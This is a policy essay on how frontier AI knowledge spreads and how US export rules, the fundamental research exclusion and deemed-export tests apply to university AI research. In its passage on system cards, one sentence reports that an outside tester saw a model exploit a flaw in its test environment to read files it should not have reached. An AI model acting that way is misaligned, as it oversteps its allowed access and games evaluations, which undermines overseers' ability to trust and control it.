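# Open Academic Research and the Security of Frontier AI Knowledge

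## What frontier AI knowledge consists of and how it spreads

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the knowledge needed to build them. A few companies hold most of that knowledge, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. But much of it began in universities, which still train the people who produce it. Academic researchers publish their findings and admit students from every country. US law has protected this openness since the 1980s through the fundamental research exclusion, which keeps ordinary publishable research outside export control. Security officials now worry that rival states or criminals can use the same openness to obtain much of the knowledge they lack.

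How justified the worry is depends on what leaks. Frontier AI knowledge can include both a model's weights, stored as a file of a trillion numbers, and a remark made over dinner. A control that protects one may do nothing to protect the other.

### The artifacts

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and for practical purposes the file that holds them is the model. The leading American labs don't disclose the size of their weights, so the best guide is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The largest V4 model from DeepSeek (2026) has 1.6 trillion of these numbers, called parameters, most of them stored at four bits each. The weights therefore total 0.8 terabytes or somewhat more, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

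Whoever receives such a file can run the model and retrain it for other purposes without doing any research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND, calls this immediate, deployable capability. Running the model still requires a server with several data-centre chips, which a state or a company can buy or rent but most hobbyists cannot. The file may not include the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the document a lab issues with a new model) describes the two as configurations of one model with identical weights. The public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users get Mythos, which has looser ones. A thief who took the weights would have no reason to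 add the stricter safeguards. The thief would not gain the ability to build the next model, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights reveal some of the methods used to make them.

Code is far smaller. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, or a few megabytes of text, and many developers have copies on their machines. A competent team that obtained it would save months of engineering. But the code cannot produce a model without data and a large cluster of chips, and a lab usually writes it for its own cluster.

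The largest artifact is the training data. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 130 terabytes, which would take about twelve days to transfer over the line that would carry the weights in two hours. Much of the raw material is on the public web. The valuable part is the selection and cleaning, along with the data a lab has bought or generated. The curated sets for the last stages of training are much smaller than the whole. A recipient would need enough chips to train a model on stolen data.

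A training recipe consists of the methods, data choices, settings and know-how that produce a model of a given ability, and it has no fixed size. For the later stages of V4, for example, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. The idea fits in a sentence, but making it work at 1.6 trillion parameters took custom software, many settings and presumably a good number of failures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same range of sizes among what they call algorithmic insights, from a tuning trick that fits into ordinary conversation to an engineering system that nobody could memorise. They saw no strong link between an insight's size and its value. The transformer, the network design underlying today's language models, is compact enough to leak in casual conversation.

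A recipe can improve every model its recipient later trains, though it doesn't include a working model. The RAND team gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had learned of it before publication would have had nothing to deploy that day but would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models. Across the field, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The recipient still needs chips, data and engineers to use a recipe, and some insights keep their value for only weeks before others find them independently.

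Evaluations test what a model can or will do, and the term covers the questions, the method and the results. A question set is usually small enough to email. If it is copied, a developer may train on the answers, perhaps by accident, and the score is then no longer a reliable measure of the model. Working records, such as transcripts of successful test runs, would be much more useful to an attacker than the results. Anthropic discloses, for example, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it falls short of replacing a rare expert. A reader can learn from this which kind of model to look for.

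Research results mostly take the form of papers, which researchers publish for others to copy. A skilled reader can often rebuild the method from a paper, but this takes effort because papers tend to leave out the settings and the failed attempts. Just knowing that an approach works is also useful. Outsiders could see from the products alone that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, performed better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept as an example of one that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer.

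### Publication, people and theft

Frontier AI knowledge spreads through publication, the movement of people, and theft. Publication includes papers, conference talks, shared code and downloadable weights. Published material is nearly free to obtain and cannot be recalled. DeepSeek released the V4 weights for public download with a report of more than fifty pages, and estimated that the model trailed the leading closed models in reasoning by three to six months. So a lagging developer can get much of what it might want to steal for free after a short wait. The estimate is DeepSeek's own, and it compares V4 with models the American labs had already released, so the gap to what those labs have internally is larger.

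Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, even if they take no files. Students graduate and go home or into industry, and professors take leave. Nearly all of this movement is lawful, and science depends on it. In AI, the movement is strongly towards companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe colleagues leaving academic posts at Stanford and the University of Texas, and add that lab staff work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. This concentrates knowledge in a few firms, among people whom other firms and other governments would like to hire.

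RAND researchers asked twenty specialists in AI and security how an adversary might obtain algorithmic insights. The group rated working through people and exploiting weaknesses in a lab's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. Because these ratings are judgments rather than counts of incidents, they give little indication of how often this happens. They are plausible, though, because an employee can give away a compact idea in conversation without meaning to, and network monitoring will not detect it.

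Theft can involve outside hackers, recruited employees or bribed suppliers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company's summary of a RAND report that its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. The totals are close, but a lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas its methods are spread across the organisation in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. In October 2023, OpenAI said that only it and its partner Microsoft held the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Outsiders could query the best models but not copy them. With insiders, the line between leaving an employer and stealing from it can blur, as in the espionage cases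 that US prosecutors have brought against employees who copied files.

### Why scientists publish

All this conflicts with a norm older than computing, that a scientist's work is finished when others can read it. Self-interest supports the norm, because an unpublished result earns its author very little. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe science as an implicit economy in which researchers put in effort and receive priority and reputation, allocated through peer review and tenure.

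The first public reason for openness is that it lets others check results. AI has become an experimental science, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) classes 94% of the papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024 as empirical. A reader can check a mathematical proof by reading it, but to verify an experiment they need the code, the data and a proper description of what the researchers did. Many public funders therefore attach openness conditions to their grants. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) points to a gap in such conditions: a team can comply in full by publishing its paper, code and data openly, even if nobody else can download, inspect or rerun the commercial model it studied.

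Researchers also need one another's results to build on. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces today's neural networks to the mid-twentieth-century work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and argues that each new architecture since, including the transformer, depended on open access to earlier ones. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google's competitors built their products on it. The industry seems to have taken this both as the best case for openness and as a warning to the next company with such an idea.

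Teaching is the most direct reason universities need open research. Doctoral students learn to do research by reproducing published work. They then need a thesis that outside examiners can read and a record that employers can judge, and they can have neither if their results are secret.

### From publishing nearly everything to publishing selectively

For most of the 2010s, company labs followed academic custom by posting preprints, releasing code and competing to present papers at conferences, partly because the researchers they wanted to hire insisted on it.

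OpenAI made the first famous exception in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and announced that it would hold back the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a paper on the method and a much smaller version of the model, then released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics called the delay a publicity exercise that kept academics from checking the work. Others thought it was a sensible rehearsal for models that would be dangerous. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University released a replica of it that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They were able to do this because OpenAI had published most of the method, even though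 it had withheld the weights.

OpenAI disclosed the number of parameters and the make-up of the training data for GPT-3 in 2020, but withheld both for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report, which ran to about a hundred pages of mostly test results and safety work, also left out the model's architecture, hardware, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered, and the same is true of most such decisions since.

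AI developers have continued to become less transparent, although the measurements need care. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reports an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, a comparison that excludes the newcomers, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose to the top, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Developers of open-weight models also disclose less than they did. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data accounted for more than 79% of open-model downloads in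 2022 and 39% in 2025.

Anthropic's high rank makes its September 2026 system card a fair test of what a comparatively open American lab now discloses. About half a page of the card's roughly 210 pages covers how the company made the model. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods and says that it then trained the model further to shape its behaviour. That section gives no parameter count, number of tokens or figure for computing power. Nearly all the rest of the card is test results, some unflattering. For example, the company reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's card in November,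 Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training section.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows the same pattern, with a few general sentences on data and training before a long account of safety tests. It also mentions that OpenAI now encrypts the model's saved weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds a little more detail on the types and quantities of data. Unlike the American documents, DeepSeek's V4 report has chapters on architecture, the training set-up, ways to fix instability and the later training stages, and DeepSeek released the weights with it. The most detailed recent public account of how to build a near-frontier model therefore comes from a Chinese company, which complicates any policy that treats American openness as the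 main way this knowledge spreads.

### The controls available

Governments, funders and companies can limit the spread in several ways. A government can classify information, which restricts it to people with security clearances. It can use export controls to require a licence for sending certain items or knowledge abroad, or for sharing them with some foreigners at home. It can also ask or require researchers to submit results for pre-publication review. A public funder can attach conditions to its grants, such as disclosure of foreign ties. A company can rely on trade secrecy, backed by contracts and the courts. Anyone with a dangerous result can withhold all or part of it through voluntary restraint, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 for nine months.

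## How the fundamental research exclusion works

Export licensing affects everyday university life more than the other controls do, because US law can treat explaining a technology to a foreign colleague on the same campus as an export (a "deemed export"). The fundamental research exclusion, which grew out of a Cold War argument about Soviet spies and American microchips, means that most academic scientists never have to apply for a licence.

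### The Corson report

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) examined whether the United States needed tighter controls on scientific information. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, sponsored the study. Most people call it the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

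Some officials already believed that the openness of American science was a weakness. In a speech that March, Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, said the KGB's network worked "like a gigantic vacuum cleaner", sucking up formulas, blueprints and know-how. He listed academia's dislike of regulation among the weaknesses it exploited. The National Academies panel recounted that agencies had begun to act on this view. They told microelectronics researchers on Pentagon contracts that export rules applied to their results, abruptly refused permission for some foreign visits, and forced the withdrawal of papers from international meetings. They also asked universities to help enforce limits on the movements of foreign scientists and students on campus.

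The panel took briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, among others. It agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, and that a significant part of the transfer had damaged national security. But among the serious losses it examined, it found no documented case that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trading and resale through third countries had all done more harm. The panel also thought that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and worked in isolated groups, so a discovery Soviet scientists read about in an American journal might not easily reach the people who could use it.

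The National Academies panel worried more about know-how. In some fields, microelectronics above all, university research had begun to include working out the practical steps for making a product, which the panel called the "recipe". The underlying science had little practical use without the recipe. People rarely learn this know-how from print or a short conversation. They learn it by working alongside a research team for a long time, as doctoral students and visiting scholars do.

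The panel argued for what it called "security by accomplishment" over a strategy of secrecy. It reasoned that secrets are short-lived because information leaks and other scientists eventually make the same discoveries. The most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. Once the atomic bomb had gone off, trained physicists anywhere could make informed guesses about its nature from known theory. Secrecy therefore only delays others, and it also slows the country that imposes it, because its researchers lose the critics who would catch their errors and the newest results to build on. The panel's example of the benefits of openness was the transistor, whose free discussion in the early 1950s greatly helped the American electronics and computer industries.

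The panel accepted that some findings would reach the Soviet Union. It considered the risk tolerable because American industry and the American military could develop new technology faster, and so would stay ahead even if both sides read the same papers. Much of the argument depends on the United States being faster than this particular rival.

The panel did allow for exceptions. It recommended no restrictions on any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all of these conditions:

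- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of the information, or the other possible sources are friendly nations with equally secure controls.

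Monoclonal antibodies failed the test because nobody could see how they would produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military importance but failed because the field was mature and slow-moving. Part of microelectronics came closest to passing.

For work that met every condition but did not warrant classification, the panel would have let the government write two restrictions into its research agreements. The government could bar nationals of named countries from working directly on a project, but not from classrooms or buildings. It could also ask to see manuscripts when researchers sent them to a publisher and take 60 days to seek changes, but it could not veto publication. The panel opposed using export regulations for these grey areas of government-funded university research, since researchers who sign an agreement at least know in advance what they are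 accepting.

### The directive of 1985

The dispute continued after the report. In early 1985, Harvard produced a study of federal restrictions, and The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report* gives national security as the justification for most of them. That September, President Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

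The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government controls it through classification. An agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards a grant, and it may not restrict research it leaves unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

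The Corson report's middle category had disappeared. An agency worried about a project could either classify it or leave it alone, and because most universities would not take on classified work, the boundary between open and classified research was clear to everyone.

The closing exception is wider than it looks, because it also covers the export control statutes Congress has passed. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that academics greeted the directive with relief, but points to a loophole in its text and in the accompanying memorandum to the cabinet. NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research. It also includes a warning that leakage from campuses could grow as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

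NSDD-189 has nonetheless lasted. In May 2010 the Pentagon issued guidance to stop the military departments from restricting the disclosure of fundamental research results, with certain exceptions, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, still treats the directive as current. But it is an instruction to federal agencies, so a researcher who wants to know whether she may share an unpublished result with a foreign colleague has to look at the export regulations.

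### The tests in the current regulation

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (15 CFR part 734) makes everything in the United States, and everything of US origin elsewhere, "subject to the EAR" unless an exception applies. Whether an export of such an item needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

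Information that is already public is not subject to the regulations. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" when the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from a library, an open conference or a website. On this reading, weights that anyone may download and redistribute count as published. The section also lets an author send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers if the author intends to make it public once they accept it.

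BIS has made exceptions to this, listed in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online edition of the rule. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Files on the internet that a user could feed straight into a machine to make a firearm also stay under the EAR. BIS is evidently willing to keep controlling a file that anyone can download if it can be used directly to cause harm.

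Section 734.8 covers unpublished research, and a researcher can read it as a series of tests. The first is that the research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and of a kind whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition does not separate basic from applied research, mention universities, or depend on who funds the work, so a company laboratory that publishes can qualify on the same terms as a university department. Developing a new way to train language models would normally pass this test because AI researchers often publish such work, but adapting a chatbot for one customer probably would not.

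The researchers must also intend to publish the technology or software in question. In practice, results meet this condition "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them without restriction. Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research counts as fundamental whether or not a journal ever accepts it. Because of the words "to the extent", the exclusion can cover only part of a project. If a lab is free to publish its paper but has agreed to keep the model's weights private, the exclusion covers the contents of the paper but not the weights.

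The exclusion treats research as intended for publication if researchers are free to publish it. It therefore arguably covers unrestricted know-how that may never appear in print, such as a doctoral student's failed training runs and half-remembered settings, even though the Corson panel most wanted to protect this kind of knowledge.

The last test is whether the researchers have accepted a restriction for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS allows some reviews before publication. A sponsor may review a manuscript solely to make sure it doesn't disclose confidential information the sponsor supplied, or solely to protect patent rights if the review delays publication only temporarily. Federal scientists may go through their own agency's review. Results covered by any other publication restriction fall outside the exclusion until the restriction expires or is lifted.

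Research can qualify for the exclusion even when the government reviews or funds it. Work that researchers voluntarily submit to government review still qualifies if they release it in line with that review. Government-funded work under specific national security controls can also qualify once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. A contract clause that only reminds researchers of export law does not count as such a control.

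### What the exclusion leaves out

The exclusion applies to the results of research, but the inputs may remain controlled, so guidance from the University of Hawaii separates "input data" from "output data". If a chip company lends a lab confidential design data that is on the control list, a foreign student may need a licence to see it, even though the student can work freely with the results. Equipment also remains controlled, because the exclusion covers only technology and software. A server full of restricted AI chips is still a restricted export even if the lab that receives it publishes all its work.

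*Resources for SRAs*, a University of South Florida guide for its research administrators, also lists as not covered by the exclusion research outside the United States, collaboration with blacklisted parties and dealings with embargoed countries. The warning about foreign research is stricter than section 734.8, which has no geographic limit. The warning about blacklists and embargoes is sound, because those restrictions apply to the people and countries involved, no matter how open the research is.

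A result also loses the exclusion and becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it proprietary, even if everyone had previously meant to publish it. This happens, for example, when a professor founds a start-up and holds back her best training method, perhaps without realizing that the exclusion no longer applies. The effect depends on the control list. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a note in a Berkeley law journal, describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed only at niche closed-weight models. For most AI methods, then, losing the exclusion has had few immediate consequences.

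The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military technology and have a narrower exemption. It protects only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company that publishes all its results could use the EAR exclusion but not this one. The ITAR definition, which Oklahoma State University reproduces in its guidance, is otherwise close to the one in NSDD-189. University research loses the protection if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the US government pays for the work and applies specific controls on access to the results.

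Most other exporters of advanced technology base their export controls on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states, including the United States, that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its General Technology Note, which the EU includes in its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research". Such research is experimental or theoretical work whose main purpose is to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The research exemption therefore depends on the purpose of the work, whereas the US exclusion depends on the freedom to publish it.

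Suppose a professor in Delft is developing a faster way to train coding models. Because her aim is practical, the EU research exemption does not cover her method before she publishes it. The US exclusion would cover a professor in Pittsburgh doing the same work with no restrictions from the first day. The European rule is less restrictive than this suggests, because EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export. The professor in Delft can normally teach her method to a foreign student in her own lab without exporting anything. She might need a licence if the method were on the control list and she emailed it to Beijing.

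### One lab, one sponsor and three contract terms

Suppose a company pays for an American university lab to train a model, and some of the technology is on the EAR's control list, so the exclusion makes a practical difference. The company's funding does not by itself affect whether the exclusion applies, but the terms of the funding can.

The company first asks for 60 days to review each manuscript so that it can file patents. The exclusion still applies. The regulation sets no maximum number of days, but the delay must be temporary and the review must serve no other purpose. If the company began using the 60 days to remove passages that would help a competitor, the exclusion would no longer cover those passages. The company could, however, check that the paper doesn't reveal anything from a confidential dataset it had lent the lab.

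If the company can veto publication, the researchers are no longer free to publish, so their results are subject to the EAR as soon as they arise, even if the company has never refused permission and promises that it never will. A foreign student working on the controlled part may then need a licence. If the company later gives up the veto, the results qualify for the exclusion again, but section 734.8 does not excuse what the lab shared without a licence in the meantime. If the veto covered only the weights, the exclusion would still apply to the rest of the project.

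A ban on foreign students is the hardest of these terms to judge, because the lab could accept it and still be free to publish every result. BIS lists limits on the participation of non-citizens as an example of a national security control, but only in a note about research that the US government funds. Privately sponsored research falls under the general definition, which requires that the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company that keeps foreigners out to protect its secrets seems to be imposing such a restriction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based limits on the research team, and it makes no exception for private sponsors. A lawyer could argue that freedom to publish should settle the matter, but few universities would want to test that argument in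 an enforcement case. A company that bars foreign students as a precaution may bring the whole project under export control, and the lab would then have to worry about every foreign colleague who hears about the work.

### Whether the rule suits AI

One criticism of the rule is that it assumes a long delay between research and use. The Corson panel expected basic research to lead to applications in perhaps 10 to 20 years. In AI the delay can be months, and a working method may be almost a saleable product already.

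Corson's own conditions are a fair test of this complaint. Frontier AI develops fast, and it is a dual-use field with many production techniques. Whether a given method would bring China a significant near-term military advantage depends on the method, and nobody outside government has good evidence. DeepSeek's V4 report shows that the United States is not the only source. The unpublished methods that keep the American labs ahead might still meet every condition, but the exclusion does not protect them, because the companies have chosen to keep them secret.

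Another complaint is that NSDD-189 works best when the government pays for sensitive research and can classify it. In 1982 the National Academies panel had already observed that commercial interests were paying for much dual-use research, and that classification and contract terms might no longer be enough. Private funding plays a much larger role in frontier AI, where companies pay for the largest training runs. The directive does not cover those runs, and the EAR exclusion covers only what the companies are free to publish and intend to publish. The exclusion therefore depends on the owner's plans rather than on how dangerous the knowledge is. Under this rule alone, a company may share even a hazardous method with foreign colleagues if it intends to publish it. Once the company decides to keep a method secret, that method becomes subject to the EAR, even if it is harmless.

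The panel's premise about a slow rival is probably its most outdated. DeepSeek estimates that it is only months behind, and Chinese AI companies are quick to use what they read. Mayer Brown describes growing challenges to the belief that open research is a strategic advantage. It cites congressional reports on joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships through which American know-how may reach the Chinese military.

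Computing researchers reply that restrictions would damage the system they are supposed to protect. In *Reclaiming the Future*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trace America's position in AI to research investments of the 1980s and 1990s. They argue that new ideas often start in universities, and that companies take them up only when they expect a profitable product. They think a new category of "sensitive but not classified" research would only hinder the flow of findings, and they want Congress to reaffirm NSDD-189. Their association represents the people whom new controls would burden. The history they give also supports funding research more than it supports leaving all of it unrestricted, though it does show how much later industry has drawn on open work.

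Aiken and colleagues also rely on *Fundamental Research Security*, a 2019 report by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. JASON accepted that foreign influence was a problem but concluded that institutions could deal with many of the cases as matters of research integrity, which includes honest disclosure of a researcher's outside commitments. In the passage they quote, JASON found that the benefits of openness and of talented foreign researchers weighed against measures that would "wall off particular areas of fundamental research". This approach suits the case of a professor who hides a second salary from a foreign university, but it is weaker where the knowledge itself is dangerous, since a student who discloses everything still learns the method. JASON was also writing before GPT-3, when the typical worry was a researcher's undeclared ties and hardly anyone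 was thinking about stolen model weights.

Cremean makes a more practical objection to new controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, regulators must consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow.

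Narrowing the exclusion would do little to protect the weights and training recipes that companies already keep secret. It would mostly affect university groups, whose papers often become public within months whatever the rule. The government would gain some control over their research during those months, and over the know-how that never gets into a paper. Controlling that know-how could be valuable, but a licensing officer would find it very hard to do.

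So far the pressure has mostly produced conditions on federal money. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* that the NSF plans to bar the researchers it funds from working with organisations on US restricted-party lists, starting in fiscal 2027. The NSF has since dropped some other contested proposals, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*. Congress also omitted from its fiscal 2026 defence bill an amendment that would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left.

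The text of the exclusion has very probably not changed. On 17 August 2026, section 734.8 still had the wording that BIS adopted in June 2016, and section 734.7 had last been amended in April 2024. BIS issued a large AI rule on 16 November 2026, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as controlling advanced chips and remote access to computing power in foreign data centres. BIS could also rewrite the exclusion by issuing a rule, without waiting for Congress.

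## How sharing knowledge with a foreign colleague becomes an export

Knowledge that falls outside the exclusion is usually subject to the EAR, but in most cases a university does not need a licence to share it with a foreign colleague, although many researchers believe it does. Much of this knowledge is not on the government's control list, so the university can share it with people of most nationalities. The university has to work through several steps to find out whether a conversation on its own campus needs a licence.

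### The steps of the test

The university first checks whether the information is subject to the EAR. Section 734.3 sets the scope, and sections 734.7 and 734.8 exclude published information and fundamental research. The remaining information is mostly confidential, such as a sponsor's design files or unpublished code.

The next step is to classify the item using the Commerce Control List (supplement 1 to part 774), which gives each listed item a code. The first digit is the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter is the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. Entry 3A090, for example, covers advanced AI chips, and 3E001 covers the knowledge needed to develop or make them. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so nearly every E entry refers to a product elsewhere on the list.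 Anything that is subject to the EAR but isn't listed is called EAR99. It needs a licence only in special cases, chiefly exports to embargoed countries or blacklisted parties, and certain military and weapons uses.

An export of this kind also requires a release. Under section 734.13, BIS counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, but not the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or receives it in speech or writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. Walking past a machine is not a release if a glance reveals nothing about how it works. BIS also doesn't consider access to a folder of files a release until someone opens the files.

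The university then needs to know the person's nationality, because the release counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, BIS generally treats a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada as Canadian. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes, to people with protected status under immigration law, such as refugees.

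The ITAR, which covers military technology, is stricter. Section 120.50, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, counts every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. Sharing controlled data with a Canadian who used to be a Chinese citizen is therefore an export to China as well as Canada. Breaking these rules can lead to prison, as it did for John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor who gave a Chinese and an Iranian student access to military drone data.

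Once the university knows the entry and the country, it can look up whether it needs a licence. Each entry lists reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the Country Chart in part 738 shows which countries each reason applies to. Part 742 adds special rules, several of which matter for AI chips. Part 740 contains the exceptions. One, in section 740.13(f), lets universities release some technology to their full-time regular employees, but it excludes nationals of arms-embargoed countries, including China, and doctoral students are often not regular employees. If no exception applies, the university must get a licence before the conversation.

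### AI training know-how and the control list

No entry now in force appears to cover general know-how about training AI models, because technology entries refer to listed products and a general-purpose language model is not one. Entry 4A004 mentions "neural computers", but the term refers to machines whose hardware imitates neurons, not software networks running on ordinary chips. The chip entries cover how to design and manufacture chips, not how to train a model on them. Know-how for a narrower system, such as a specialised hacking tool, could still fall under an entry.

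BIS has twice put part of AI on the list. In January 2020 it imposed a temporary control on certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. It used a set of entries meant for emerging technologies, which eCFR's *Regional stability* (section 742.6) describes. Such an entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS can normally extend it only twice, and only if the government has asked other countries to adopt the same control. The imaging control ended in January 2023. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, BIS had identified 46 emerging technologies for control since 2018, and this was the only one it controlled unilaterally. So BIS had strongly preferred controls that its allies shared. It has no shared control on training methods to build on.

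The other attempt was entry 4E091, which covered the weights of some advanced models but not the knowledge of how to train them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced the entry, but BIS never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

BIS could still act quickly by using the emerging-technology entries for an item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, if the Defense and State Departments agree. But an entry for training methods would be hard to write. It would have to separate the methods that keep the leading labs ahead from those that every machine-learning course teaches, and that distinction changes every few months.

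### A Chinese doctoral student in an AI lab

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a student visa, with no permanent residency elsewhere, joins an American university lab. The lab trains models on a server with AI chips that require a licence to ship to China. A chip company has lent the lab confidential design documents, and another sponsor has supplied its own training code. The student runs jobs on the server, reads the documents and works with the code.

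Running jobs needs no licence, because the student gets computing time and results but learns nothing controlled about designing or making the chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS's November 2026 rule narrows that position for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, but a student in an American university lab is not such a customer. The lab can also show her how to operate the server, because BIS treats knowledge as "use" technology only if it covers all of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and instructions for submitting a job cover only operation.

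The student can probably read the design documents without a licence, because section 742.6(a)(6)(iv) exempts deemed exports from the advanced-chip licence requirements. The exemption matters because the documents are confidential and fall under 3E001, and opening them releases their contents to her. As borrowed inputs, they also fall outside the fundamental research exclusion. The exemption was in force in June 2026. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amended a neighbouring paragraph to require chip licences for five more countries. Its stated targets are data centres, smuggling routes and chip factories abroad, so the exemption probably still applies.

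The government restricts the chips but lets Chinese nationals read the plans without a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a law firm's summary of a report by the Commerce Department's inspector general, gives the agencies' reasons. They thought that licensing could damage American companies' technological lead, and that the companies already had good reason to guard their own secrets. The inspector general did not dispute the exemption, but complained that BIS had no programme for checking whether the companies' safeguards worked and had declined to draw up a plan to reduce the risk of leaks. That criticism seems fair, since the exemption relies on those safeguards.

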